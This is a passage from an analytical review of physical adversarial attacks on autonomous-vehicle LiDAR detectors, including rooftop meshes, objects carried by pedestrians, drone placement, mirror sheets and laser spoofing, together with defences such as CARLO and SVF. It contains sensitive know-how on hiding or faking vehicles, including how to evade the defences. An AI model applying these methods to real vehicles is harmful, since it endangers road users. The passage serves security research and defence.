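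Their other objection is that the object hides only itself. This limits the harm to a collision with something small, though Cao and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an attacker could make a cone weigh over 100 kg by filling it with metal. It also affects the choice of defence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, remove an adversarial object's points before detection so that the vehicle it was hiding reappears. Deleting the points of an object that hides itself would instead make it impossible to detect.

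### Ordinary objects in unusual combinations

Printing becomes expensive as the target grows. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes decoys that cars detect from one side but not from another. One design has two car-sized side panels with an open channel between them. From behind, laser beams pass through the channel, and a miniature of the optimised design returned almost no points. The researchers built a full-size prototype of the starting shape by hand but printed the optimised one only at 1:35 scale, because a full-size version would have required industrial manufacturing.

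Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVANISH*, avoid printing altogether. Their target is a pedestrian, and the attack consists of things the pedestrian carries.

Li and colleagues first tested six detectors in three scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The detectors found an unaltered pedestrian in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector and the scene. Changes to the pedestrian's own shape or reflected intensity affected some detectors much more than others. Adding objects such as boxes and umbrellas reduced the detection rate to between 10% and 38% for all six. In a separate experiment, they covered parts of the pedestrian's body with cubes. The detectors missed the pedestrian in 80.4% of cases on average with the torso covered, 78.1% with the feet covered and 52.3% with the head covered.

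The attack searches over text prompts such as "holding an umbrella above the head". Each prompt combines one of 7 verbs, one of 13 objects and one of 8 positions, which gives 728 combinations. A text-to-3D model turns the prompt into a 3D model of a person with the object, and the software renders it into a LiDAR scene and passes the points to a detector.

Words are discrete, so Li and colleagues do the search on the numbers that represent them. A text encoder converts each prompt *i* into an array *Eᵢ*, and the 3D model receives a weighted mixture

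*E* = Σ *wᵢ Eᵢ*

The weights are products of three sets of numbers, one each for verbs, objects and positions. Gumbel-Softmax pushes each set towards a single choice while keeping it differentiable. The loss is the highest confidence among the detector's boxes that overlap the true box by more than 0.5 IoU, with a floor of 0.1. In practice the search stops once every matching box falls below 0.1, because the loss is then constant and has no gradient, although Li and colleagues say the floor keeps gradients flowing.

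For real-world use, the researchers restrict the search to objects they own and have modelled in 3D, then arrange these to resemble the generated shape. A further optimisation gives each real object a weight, which they describe as adjusting its position, rotation and scale. A single number cannot specify all three, and the person setting up the scene also relies on pictures of the generated shape from several angles. The 3D model also introduces errors, sometimes putting an umbrella far from the leg it should be next to or producing a shape that is inconsistent from one view to another.

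In CARLA, the attack succeeded against PointRCNN in 94.6% of cases, compared with 79.3% for Li and colleagues' reimplementation of Tu and colleagues' method, which was originally for objects on car roofs. Random prompts, a more informative baseline, succeeded 71.0% of the time on average over the six detectors. The full method reached 87.7%, and optimising only the verb gave 62.8%. So most of the effect comes from carrying something bulky, and the full optimisation adds about 17 percentage points. There are only 728 prompts, so an attacker could also try them all.

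The physical test used a stationary car with a 128-beam LiDAR on a test field. Five people took part, one of them carrying the adversarial object, and Li and colleagues evaluated ten poses as that person walked towards the car. They had first adapted the detectors to the site with about 5,000 labelled real frames. They counted an attack as successful when the detector produced no box for the person, or only one whose IoU with the true box was below 0.1. This definition is demanding because a slightly misplaced box does not count as a miss.

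With 128 beams, the reported success rates are 81.6% to 90.6% for a person walking towards the car and 72.0% to 83.2% for one walking across its path. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *OBJVanish*, describes the evasion as consistent, which is generous for the second range. It is unclear how much of this came from the real sensor, because the same set of results includes 32-beam and 64-beam LiDARs and two speeds, while the described set-up has one 128-beam LiDAR on a parked car.

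The results also lack the comparison that made the drive-by test useful. Li and colleagues give no physical detection rate for people carrying nothing, although four of the five participants could have provided one. They also give no physical rate for people carrying randomly chosen objects, though the simulation results for random prompts suggest it would have been low.

It seems unlikely that anyone would use this as an attack, because it endangers the person carrying the object. The finding is more useful as a warning about ordinary pedestrians, since in simulation these detectors missed most people carrying boxes, pushing wheelchairs or holding umbrellas.

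## Objects that hide a vehicle

A car returns far more laser points than a pedestrian, and an attacker cannot easily cover it up. Tu and colleagues left the car unchanged and put an object on its roof. They wanted a universal object, which an attacker could make once and use on any small car in any scene. They chose the roof because an object there stays in place under its own weight and doesn't get in the way of other traffic. Other vehicles also block it from view less often than they would block an object on the bonnet or boot. They worked entirely in simulation, rendering the object into KITTI scenes.

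### One object for thousands of roofs

To try one object on thousands of recorded cars, Tu and colleagues first had to find each car's roof. The sensor sits only slightly higher than a roof, so few beams land on it, and they inferred its position from the shape of the whole car. They took a library of car models and stored each one as a signed distance function *F*, which gives the distance from any point to the car's surface and is zero on the surface itself. Principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of examples differ, reduced each model to a short list of numbers *z*. For each recorded car they looked for the *z* that minimises

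Σ *F*(*p*; *z*)²

where *p* runs over the recorded points inside the car's labelled box. A point 10 cm off the model's surface adds 0.01 m² to the sum. The top 20 cm of the fitted model served as the roof, and the object went at a fixed position relative to its centre, turned to match the car's heading. They discarded cars with fewer than ten points, which left 6,864 for training and 6,544 for validation.

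The object starts as a sphere with 162 vertices and 320 triangles. Each coordinate of a vertex has the form

± *b* σ(*u*)

The sigmoid σ maps any number *u* into the range from 0 to 1, so the optimiser can change *u* freely without moving the vertex past the limit *b*, which is 0.7 m horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. The sign stays fixed, so a vertex cannot cross to the other side of the centre. Since the limits apply on both sides of the centre, the object can be up to 1.4 m long, 1.4 m wide (nearly the width of a small car) and 1 m high. It can also slide up to 10 cm horizontally, but it cannot move vertically, because it could then sink into the roof or hover above it.

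### Suppressing every box at once

If an attacker suppresses only the best of a car's overlapping boxes, the next best survives non-maximum suppression in its place. Tu and colleagues therefore attack every box whose confidence and IoU with the true box are both above 0.1. They minimise

Σ −IoU × log(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the box's confidence and the logarithm is natural.

Suppose a car has two such boxes. Box A has a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 × 2.30 = 1.84. Box B has a confidence of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.4, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.37, for a total of 2.21. The network gets each confidence by passing a raw score through a sigmoid, and the gradient of each term with respect to that raw score is the IoU times the confidence. This is 0.72 for A and 0.24 for B, so at first, lowering A's score reduces the total three times as fast as lowering B's. Once A's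 confidence has dropped to 0.2, its gradient is only 0.16, and lowering B's score reduces the total faster.

The loss suppresses box B even though the box is too far out of place to count as a detection at IoU 0.7. The optimisation therefore goes further than the success measure requires, which makes it less likely that most of the "hidden" cars were only slightly misplaced. The loss uses IoU only as a weight, so it is designed to lower the boxes' confidence, not to move them. Cheng and colleagues propose versions of the loss that do both.

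A second term keeps the surface smooth. It adds up the squared distance from each vertex to the average position of its neighbours, then multiplies the sum by 0.001. If lengths are in metres, a vertex that sticks out by 10 cm adds 0.00001 to the loss, which is tiny next to 2.21, so the term probably matters mainly for choosing between shapes that hide cars about equally well.

### Two ways to search

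When Tu and colleagues have access to the detector, they backpropagate the loss gradient through the ray-casting formula to the vertices. The occupancy grid in standard PIXOR blocks this gradient, so they also use a genetic algorithm that needs only the detector's outputs.

The algorithm keeps 16 candidate meshes. In each generation, it preserves the best one and replaces the others with meshes that each combine the parameters of two old ones. Better candidates are more likely to become parents, and some of the offspring receive random noise. If the best score hasn't improved for 100 generations, the algorithm halves both the amount of noise and the chance of adding it. Each score is an average over 100 queries, so a generation takes roughly 1,600 runs of the detector, which is feasible for an attacker who has a copy of the software but not for one who can only watch a car drive past.

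The two searches did about equally well on the PIXOR variant with density voxels, where both work. The starting sphere had little effect on detection, so a bulky object on the roof is not enough by itself to hide the vehicle.

### How often the car disappears

Tu and colleagues used the genetic search to optimise an object against each of the four detectors. The objects hid the car in 77.3% of cases for PIXOR, 80.9% for the density variant (the source of the 80% in their abstract), 57.5% for PointPillars and 32.3% for PointRCNN. Most of the objects did worse on other designs.

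They attributed PointRCNN's resistance to the number of proposals it makes for a nearby car. To check this, they plotted the attack's success by the car's position and found that it was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance.

This is consistent with the explanation but does not rule out others. Nearby cars were also the hardest to hide from standard PIXOR, which has no proposals tied to individual points. When PIXOR used density voxels, nearby cars became the easiest to hide. Tu and colleagues suspect this is because density voxels give an attacker finer control where there are many points.

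A more controlled experiment replaced PIXOR's input grid with the learned pillars of PointPillars and kept the rest of the network and the training the same. The new version was significantly more robust. PIXOR's grid only records which height slices contain a point. A network that processes individual points before flattening them into a top view may be better at distinguishing a roof from an object on it. No similar experiment isolates the effect of PointRCNN's proposals.

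### A couch on the roof

An abstract lump on a car would attract attention, so Tu and colleagues also started from 3D models of everyday objects. The optimiser could move each vertex by up to 3 cm, slide the object by up to 10 cm and turn it to any heading. A separate classifier still recognised the altered objects in 92% to 99.9% of cases.

The table gives attack success rates against PIXOR in per cent, along with the results for two defences.

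| Object | Unaltered | Optimised | Optimised, after training on random meshes | Optimised, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | – | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Couch | 23.3 | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 26.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Cabinet | 20.7 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Table | 18.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Bike | 19.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Chair | 14.1 | 23.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

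An unaltered couch on a car's roof made PIXOR miss 23.3% of the cars it had detected without one. The detector failed because its training data contained hardly any roof cargo, so a family moving house could cause the same failure by accident. Optimising the couch's shape, which requires an attacker, raised the rate by a further 45 percentage points. Optimisation raised it much less for bikes and chairs, perhaps because their thin parts leave little surface to reshape.

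The two kinds of failure are less distinct than these numbers suggest. Tu and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from the 3 cm dents and how much from turning and sliding the couch. Someone could tie down an ordinary couch at a bad angle by accident, so if rotation accounted for much of the gain, accidental failures could be considerably more common than 23.3% for some ways of loading a car.

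### Training on random cargo

If unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem, training the detector on more roof cargo should help. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with a random object on one car in every training scene. To make each object, they scattered between 50 and 200 points, joined them into a solid of tetrahedra, and removed outer pieces at random. This training requires no knowledge of any particular attack.

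They also tried adversarial training, in which the detector trains on objects optimised against it. Fully optimising an object for every training step would take too much computation, so they alternated between one small change to the mesh and one to the detector, restarting from a new random mesh every 30 steps.

They then optimised a new object against each retrained detector. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4% after training on random meshes and to 10.8% after adversarial training. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, with average precision at 74.4 before retraining, 74.9 after training on random meshes and 74.0 after adversarial training.

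Random objects thus gave most of the benefit of retraining. For all six everyday objects, the optimised version fooled the retrained detector less often than the unaltered version had fooled the original detector. This is good evidence that much of the weakness came from a gap in the training data.

The test is also fair, because the attacker could optimise against the defended model. However, it covers only one detector, and the attacker used the same genetic search and kept the object on the roof. Zhang and colleagues write that training-based defences have proved only marginally effective, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their criticism is more plausible for attacks unlike anything in the training data, such as objects that float beside the car.

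### Position instead of shape

In 2021, Zhu, Miao and colleagues described an attack that doesn't need a specially shaped object, in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* They looked for positions around a car where any object that reflects laser light would disturb the detector. They reasoned that a few extra points near the edge of a car distort its outline, and that the exact arrangement of those points hardly matters.

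The aim is to find the smallest set of positions *X* that hides the car. Let *L*(*X*) be the highest confidence among the boxes that overlap the car by more than 0.1 IoU when there are points at every position in *X*. The car counts as hidden once *L*(*X*) falls below the detection threshold. The method tries 1,000 random sets of 20 to 50 positions in a space of 4 by 4 by 1 m above the car, and keeps the sets with the lowest *L*(*X*). It then removes positions that contribute little. To find these, it repeatedly takes four positions *R* out of the set and gives every position the score

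exp(*L*(no objects) − *L*(*X*)) × average of exp(*L*(*X* without *R*) − *L*(*X*))

where the average covers the trials in which that position was among the four removed.

Suppose the confidence is 0.95 without any objects and 0.40 with all of them. The first factor is then e^0.55, or 1.73. If removing four of the positions raises the confidence to 0.80, the second factor for that trial is e^0.40, or 1.49, and the product is about 2.6. If removing another four changes nothing, the second factor is 1 and the product is 1.73. The method rebuilds the set starting with the highest-scoring positions and keeps a position only if it lowers the confidence further.

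Zhu and colleagues tested the attack against the PIXOR detector on 200 KITTI frames. When they started from 50 positions per set, they hid the car in 93% of cases, with an average of 5.3 positions left. When they started from 20, they hid it in 77% of cases, with about three left. Two positions or fewer were enough in more than half of the successful cases. Shifting the objects by up to 40 cm barely changed the success rate, and larger objects worked better.

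The conditions differ too much for these results to show that placement is more effective than the rooftop object. Zhu and colleagues chose new positions for every frame, while Tu and colleagues used a single shape for thousands of cars. A car also counted as hidden when the detector's confidence fell below 0.7, a high threshold that excluded even a box with a confidence of 0.65. But a misplaced box above the threshold still counted as a detection, which it would not have under the IoU 0.7 rule.

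The simulated objects were random clusters, usually of four points. Nothing ensured that a laser beam would pass through each point, so the simulation was close to unconstrained digital editing. In the physical test, which matters more, Zhu and colleagues flew two commercial drones at the computed positions while a car with a LiDAR drove towards them, and they reported a success rate of 88.5%. The positions are fixed in advance, so the target presumably has to stand still. Holding drones at fixed positions is much easier than keeping them in formation around moving traffic, but the attack still requires scans of the target from several directions and distances beforehand.

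Carefully placed objects can also shift a vehicle's detected box instead of removing it. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* describes how pieces of cardboard around a parked car shift its detected box over time, so that an approaching car's software predicts that the parked car will move into its path. In a first road experiment, random positions produced a harmless error. Positions from a brute-force search produced a dangerous error, which disappeared when the approaching car drove faster. The researchers therefore optimised the attack for the moment the car reaches one chosen point on the road, and report collision rates of up to 63% on nuScenes.

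### False shadows

Materials can deceive a detector by returning no light to the sensor. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes *Shadow Hack*, an attack that uses a flat mirror sheet on the road. The mirror deflects the laser pulses away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the ground points. The gap resembles a LiDAR shadow, and some detectors report a car there, so the attack creates a ghost object instead of hiding a vehicle.

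The explanation is that KITTI's annotators also labelled cars that were partly or completely hidden from the sensor. Kobayashi and colleagues counted 28,242 labelled cars, of which 332 contain no points and about a tenth contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on such examples can learn to treat an empty patch of a certain shape as evidence of a car.

They optimised the shape of the sheet in a simulator against PointPillars and got the best results with nearly rectangular gaps about as long as a car. In simulation, the ghost car appeared in essentially every frame between 11 and 21 m from the sensor. SECOND-IoU, a voxel-based detector, detected it between 8 and 23 m. PointRCNN never detected it, because it builds its boxes from points it has classified as part of an object, and a gap contains no points.

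In a bench test with a real mirror sheet and a stationary sensor, PointPillars detected the ghost in all 50 frames at 10 m and in 98% at 15 m, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 m. SECOND-IoU detected it in 98% of frames at 10 m, 12% at 20 m and none at the other distances. The attack worked over a much narrower range of distances than in simulation. Both detectors used a confidence threshold of 0.1, so even boxes with very low confidence counted as detections.

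A more serious limit is that the attack depends on how the training data is labelled. It failed on PointPillars models trained on nuScenes and on Lyft's driving dataset, where annotators label only objects with at least some LiDAR points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI in a similar way, the attack became much less effective on that dataset too. They argue that carmakers still need labels for hidden objects, because a car should keep track of a vehicle that briefly disappears behind another. This may be right, but *Shadow Hack* still exploits one labelling policy more than a general weakness in LiDAR detection.

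The BBValidator defence raises the bottom of each detected box slightly to exclude the road, counts the LiDAR points left inside, and rejects the box if there are too few. With the bottom raised by 5 cm and a minimum of eight points, it rejected the ghost in all 111 attacked frames. Average precision on KITTI changed by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

The drawback may be larger than that suggests, because a distant or half-hidden car can easily return fewer than eight points. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that a higher minimum sometimes made the LiDAR detector miss real vehicles, which the camera then detected. All 111 frames also came from the original attack, whereas an attacker who knew about the point count could try adding a few small reflective objects on top of the sheet.

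### Removing the object's points

Counting points does not help when the detector misses a real car. The defence by Zhang and colleagues uses the raw point cloud instead, because a hidden car still returns laser points. If there is a car-like cluster ahead but no detection, the software treats the cluster as suspicious.

The next step is to separate the car from whatever is disturbing the detector. Adversarial objects can have almost any shape, but cars look much alike, so Zhang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the car's surface from the mixed cluster. It produces either 128 or 512 surface points, depending on how many points the cluster has, because the denser version tends to invent surface outside the car when the input is sparse. For each point *p* in the cluster the software then computes

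*d* = min ‖*p* − *q*‖²

over all estimated surface points *q*. If *d* is greater than a threshold, the software deletes the point, and the detector runs again on what remains. The network and the threshold train together, since a rougher surface estimate needs a looser threshold.

The tests covered Tu and colleagues' rooftop object, a later version with a surface better suited to LiDAR sampling, the placement attack, and a backdoor attack that relied on tampering with the detector's training data. With PIXOR, the defence recovered 88.3% to 95.0% of the hidden cars, depending on the attack and the distance. Each of these figures comes from only 60 frames, so small differences between them mean little. An earlier defence based on reinforcement learning recovered 75% to 88.3% but took two to three seconds per frame, compared with less than 0.06 seconds for the new one. Smoothing the point cloud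 recovered only 11.7% of cars hidden by placement. Looking for LiDAR shadows recovered 83.3% but took 17 seconds, and a mirror on the road might well fool it.

On a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, the defence and PIXOR together took 0.12 seconds per frame, slightly too slow for a sensor that turns ten times a second. Using PointPillars instead of PIXOR cut the time to 0.09 seconds, which is fast enough.

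The defence also coped with unfamiliar attacks. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, it recovered 86.7% to 91.7% of cars. After training only on random clusters of points, it recovered 85% to 90% of cars hidden by placement at 10 to 20 m, and 72% to 77% at 40 to 50 m. Billboards, bus shelters and other roadside objects caused false cars in at most 2.1% of simulated frames. In road tests with cardboard around a parked saloon car, it recovered 86.7% to 93.3%, and 80% when the target was a van. (The poster that Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026 describes the same work.)

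No attacker in these tests had optimised against the defence. In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues forced the placement attack to put its objects between the two cars, where they also block part of the target. The defence still recovered 86.7%, but the attacker was trying to fool only PIXOR.

An attacker who knew the method could try at least two obvious things. The first is keeping the object's points close to the car's surface. The learned threshold is 0.08 and the formula squares the distance, so if the coordinates are in metres, points up to 28 cm from the estimated surface stay in the cloud. The second is to avoid triggering the defence, which starts only when a cluster has no matching detection. Cardboard that shifts a parked car's bounding box without removing it would probably go unnoticed. The simpler defence from 2020 has passed a harder test against informed attacks, because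 Tu and colleagues optimised new objects against the detectors they had retrained.

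## Making a detector report a vehicle that is not there

Kobayashi and colleagues created a ghost car by laying a mirror sheet on the road, which removes points from the LiDAR scan. LiDAR spoofing, the more common way to create a ghost object, adds points by sending laser light into the sensor.

### How a delayed pulse becomes a false point

A LiDAR treats the light that arrives after each pulse as an echo of that pulse. An attacker who sends a similar flash of light can therefore choose the distance of the resulting point by timing the flash's arrival. A flash that arrives 40 nanoseconds after the sensor fires produces a point 6 m away, wherever the light came from.

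The simplest method is to reply to each of the sensor's pulses as it arrives. If the attacker stands 20 m away, the pulse and the reply each take 67 nanoseconds, so the false point appears at 20 m. Any delay in the equipment makes it appear farther away. To put a point at 6 m, the attacker has to send the reply 27 nanoseconds before the sensor fires. This is possible if the sensor fires in a fixed sequence, because an attacker who detects one pulse can predict the following ones. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest unpredictable firing as a defence, although it would make the sensor more complex.

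The direction of the false points is harder to control than their distance. The false light has to arrive while the sensor is facing roughly towards the attacker, so the points fall within a narrow window around the attacker's direction. They are strong and stable near the centre of the window and less reliable at its edges.

### From ten points to two hundred

In 2015, Petit and colleagues relayed a LiDAR's pulses from a different position and created points farther from the sensor than their equipment. According to *Shadow-Catcher*, they could not create an object within 20 m of the sensor. Shin and colleagues (2017) placed points nearer than their equipment, but only ten, in a single horizontal line.

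Cao and colleagues reproduced that attack with better equipment. They created about 100 points, spread over 8 degrees horizontally and all 16 of the VLP-16's vertical angles. About 60 of these were stable, which they took as the attacker's limit. A year later, Sun and colleagues reached 200 stable points within 10 degrees on the same sensor model.

At a distance of 6 m, the ten-degree window is about 1.05 m wide, a little over half the width of a car. If the sensor measures every 0.2 degrees, the window contains about 800 measurements, and the attacker controls a quarter of them.

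Both teams measured these limits on a VLP-16 but tested their attacks on road scenes from an HDL-64E, which has 64 beams. Cao and colleagues argue that the two sensors are similar enough for the same laser to work on both. They also point out that the HDL-64E runs through its 64 vertical angles in about the time the VLP-16 needs for its 16, so the attacker could not reach more angles. The attacker would then create the same number of false points, while a real car would return several times as many.

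### Adv-LiDAR

Cao and colleagues first added recorded false points, both their own and Shin and colleagues', to road scenes, but Apollo reported no obstacle. Rotating the points to 100 different directions around the car did not help. Apollo also reported no obstacle for 100 random patterns of 160 points each, which is more than their laser could produce, so a shortage of points was not the only problem. The failure may be specific to the Apollo version, because Sun and colleagues later found that unoptimised recordings from their stronger equipment fooled Apollo 5.0.

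Adv-LiDAR, the attack that Cao and colleagues then developed, searches for a better position for the recorded points. It solves

minimise *L*(*x* ⊕ *t′*), with *t′* = Φ(*G*(*T*; θ, τ, *s*))

*T* is a set of recorded false points. The function *G* rotates them around the sensor by an angle θ, moves them nearer or farther by τ, and multiplies their heights by *s*. As before, Φ computes Apollo's features for each grid cell. The optimiser adjusts only these three numbers, compared with hundreds of coordinates for an adversarial mesh.

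The symbol ⊕ stands for merging the false points' features with those of the road scene, *x*, since plain addition would be wrong for most features. Suppose a cell contains four road points with a mean height of 0.1 m, and two false points with a mean height of 1 m land in it. The count becomes 6, the mean height becomes (4 × 0.1 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 0.4 m, and the maximum height is the larger of the two maxima. Gradients can pass through these formulas to the three numbers.

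Apollo discards cells with low objectness and clusters with low positiveness, so the loss combines the two:

*L* = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) × *w*

The weight *w* is largest where the ghost vehicle should appear and decreases with distance from that spot. With *w* = 1, a cell with an objectness of 0.2 and a positiveness of 0.3 adds 0.94 to the loss. If those values rise to 0.9 and 0.8, the cell adds only 0.28.

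Gradients alone work poorly here because the loss is almost flat over large distances and bumpy over small ones. With small steps, the optimiser gets stuck in the nearest dip, and with large steps it follows gradients that mostly reflect the bumps. Adv-LiDAR therefore optimises from each point on a grid of starting angles and distances across the target area.

With 60 points, this combined search made Apollo report an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead in about 75% of cases. Cao and colleagues report a success rate of about 30% for optimisation alone. Elsewhere in the paper they give lower averages, 18.9% without the sampling and 43.3% with it, probably because these include weaker attacks with 20 and 40 points. They call this a 2.65-fold improvement, but the two figures give 2.3. Apollo labelled every successful false obstacle as a vehicle, although the loss has no term favouring a particular label.

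### What the laser did and what the computer did

Cao and colleagues recorded the original false points indoors with a sensor, but they used software to move them, stretch them and add them to Baidu's recording of a road in Sunnyvale, California. Apollo's actual perception software processed the result.

Moving the points in software could also put them where the sensor has no beam. A false point 10 m away and 1 m below the sensor lies about 6 degrees below the horizontal. If it is moved to 5 m away at the same height, it lies about 11 degrees below, so a different beam would have to record it. The VLP-16's beams are 2 degrees apart, so there may not be one at that angle.

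All 300 test sweeps came from a single 30-second drive, but the attack was fairly robust within it. A pattern of 60 points optimised for one sweep still worked more than 75% of the time, on average, over the next 15 sweeps, or about 1.5 seconds. Cao and colleagues also recorded five new sets of false points and applied the same shifts to them, which worked 82% to 90% of the time. This suggests the attacker does not need to control every point exactly.

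In one successful attack, Apollo reported a ghost containing 283 points, of which 20 were false and the rest were ordinary reflections from the road. Apollo's top-down grid loses much of the height information, so the clustering step can combine road points and false points into one obstacle. Cao and colleagues propose removing ground points beforehand as a defence, which might stop some of these ghosts.

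### Half-hidden cars with nothing in front

Clustering with the road cannot fully explain false detections by detectors that work differently from Apollo's. Sun and colleagues started from the fact that 60 fake points had been enough to make a detector report a car, while a real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000. They looked for situations in which a real car returns very few points and found two: the car is far away, or something in front of it blocks most of the beams.

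In one experiment, researchers took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved each car's points to between 5 and 8 m from the sensor, without the objects that had been hiding it. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every car, and their confidence almost always changed by less than 10%. The same happened when the researchers moved 100 cars that had been more than 30 m away.

A real car standing 6 m away in plain view could not return only a few dozen points, because the other beams would have to pass straight through it. Detectors miss this because their training data contains many cars with few points, which they have to detect, so the network learns to infer a whole car from a visible corner. Sun and colleagues suggest that it doesn't learn to check whether something is blocking the rest of the car because the obstruction may be several metres closer to the sensor, while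 convolutions mainly process neighbouring points together.

Partly hidden cars are more useful to an attacker than distant ones. A fully visible car 1.8 m wide spans about 17 degrees at 6 m, too wide for the laser's 10-degree window. One partly hidden car consisted of 38 points across 4.92 degrees, or about half a metre at that distance, and it fooled all three detectors.

Sun and colleagues' attack needs no gradients, queries or copy of the detector. They collected 100 point patterns from occluded cars in KITTI and rendered another 100 from a partly blocked 3D car model. They moved each point onto the nearest beam, removed any that exceeded the laser's limits, and added the patterns to about 15,000 KITTI scenes.

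With more than 60 false points, all three detectors reported a car in over 80% of scenes, and the rate levelled off at about 85%. The upper end is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues give a rate above 95% for the full 200 points when describing their defences. The attack still succeeded around 70% of the time when the patterns were distorted by about 10 cm. Adv-LiDAR's patterns are much more specialised, and 20 that worked on Apollo 5.0 all failed on the other two detectors.

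The physical evidence is more limited than the simulated evidence. Sun and colleagues produced only two of the patterns with the laser equipment, one with 140 points and one with 47, and could control a point's distance only to within about 10 cm. When added to KITTI scenes, the two patterns fooled Apollo 5.0 in 87.7% of cases, PointPillars in 98.1% and PointRCNN in 74.9%. This is better evidence than Adv-LiDAR offers, because the laser produced the patterns that fooled the detectors, but it is still a bench test that did not involve aiming a laser at a moving car.

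Retraining helped much less than against rooftop objects. Sun and colleagues added two fake cars of 60 points to every KITTI training scene. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but accuracy on KITTI's hardest cars dropped by more than 10 percentage points. A detector can learn to ignore a strange object on a roof because it looks different from a car, but the fake cars' points look exactly like those of a real, half-hidden car, so a detector that learns to reject them will also miss real cars.

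### Looking for beams that pass through the car

The difference lies in the space around the points. Sun and colleagues designed CARLO to run after the detector and test whether each reported box could contain something solid. It first looks at the beams that point towards the box and computes

*g* = points behind the box / all points on those beams

A solid car stops nearly all the beams that point towards its bounding box, so *g*, the fraction that pass through the box and hit something behind it, should be low. If 2,000 beams point towards the box of a fake car and the attacker controls 60 of them, up to 1,940 can pass through, so *g* can be as high as 0.97.

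This check takes about 5 milliseconds per box but is unreliable when the detector's box is slightly misplaced, because road points then blur the difference. For doubtful cases, CARLO divides the box into cubes of 25 cm and traces every beam through them. It marks each cube that a beam crosses as empty and computes

*f* = empty cubes / all cubes in the box

CARLO, a defense against these attacks, divides a detected vehicle's bounding box into small cubes, traces the laser beams through it, and marks the cubes they cross. A box 4 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high contains about 600 cubes. Beams stop at a real car's near surface, so most of the cubes behind it stay unmarked. If the vehicle is not there, beams cross most of the box. Tracing takes about 100 milliseconds per box, which is too slow for every detection. CARLO uses it only in doubtful cases, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

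The CARLO defense reduced the attack's mean success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected marked vehicles that were not there, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 m away. It also slightly improved the detectors' ordinary accuracy by removing some of their own mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

Sun and colleagues then attacked CARLO with full knowledge of how it works. A laser that can spoof so few points cannot block many beams, so they tried instead to shrink the detector's box to reduce the empty space inside it. They added the box's volume to Adv-LiDAR's loss and minimised the sum. The attack failed, but the test was weak because the optimiser could only rotate and shift the whole pattern of points, which hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker who rearranged individual points, or searched many patterns for ones that produce small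 boxes, might do better.

An attacker can also get around CARLO by faking a small object, such as a pedestrian. *Shadow-Catcher* applied CARLO's checks to pedestrians and found that the values of *g* for real and fake ones overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The value of *f* was zero for most pedestrians, whether their point clouds were complete or cut down to 60 points, because a pedestrian's box is so small that it contains little empty space to measure. The 5.5% figure therefore applies to ghost cars and is weak evidence about ghost pedestrians.

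### A detector that works from the sensor's viewpoint

Sun and colleagues' other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. It projects the points onto an image from the sensor's position, with a column for each horizontal angle and a row for each vertical angle. In this front view, a half-hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, even if the two are 20 m apart on the road. A fake car's points are scattered among background points that a solid car would have blocked.

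In SVF, a segmentation network first uses the front view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. SVF then attaches this probability to the point and passes both to an ordinary detector. The order matters, since two older designs that combine the front view with other views side by side were as vulnerable as plain PointPillars in Sun and colleagues' tests. Blanking out the front-view features hardly affected those designs' accuracy, so they depended mostly on the other views.

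With SVF, the attack's mean success rate fell to about 2.3%. Average precision for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level dropped from 76.9% to 74.1% with PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% with PointRCNN. A carmaker would have to decide whether blocking a few more fake vehicles is worth missing some real ones. SVF also requires retraining, which CARLO does not.

Sun and colleagues' attack on SVF tries to raise the vehicle probability that the segmentation network assigns to the false points. No pattern reached an average probability of 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. But the optimiser could again only move each pattern as a whole. Attackers have the most control over a false point's distance, and no attack in this study adjusted the distances individually against either defence.

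Both defences depend on the attacker being able to inject relatively few points. Sun and colleagues estimate that with about 1,500 points, an attacker could create a fake car that software could not distinguish from a real one. In that case, they say, the safest response would be to brake.

### The missing shadow

*Shadow-Catcher* checks the ground behind the object instead of the object's own box, so it also works for pedestrians and cyclists. In 120 KITTI scenes, its designers found that 597 of 607 labelled objects had shadows. The other ten stood directly in front of something else, such as a person in front of a car.

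Take a ghost car whose rear is 6 m from a sensor 2 m above a flat road. The detector's box is 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, so its far end is 10 m away. If *H* is the height of the sensor, *h* the height of the object and *d* the distance to its far end, a real object's shadow has the length

*l* = *d h* / (*H* − *h*)

The shadow would be 10 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 30 m long, so a real car would hide the road from 10 to 40 m from the sensor. Lines from the sensor past the car's rear corners mark the sides of the shadow, which is 3 m wide at 10 m and 4.5 m wide at 15 m. The first 5 m of the shadow cover about 19 m² of road.

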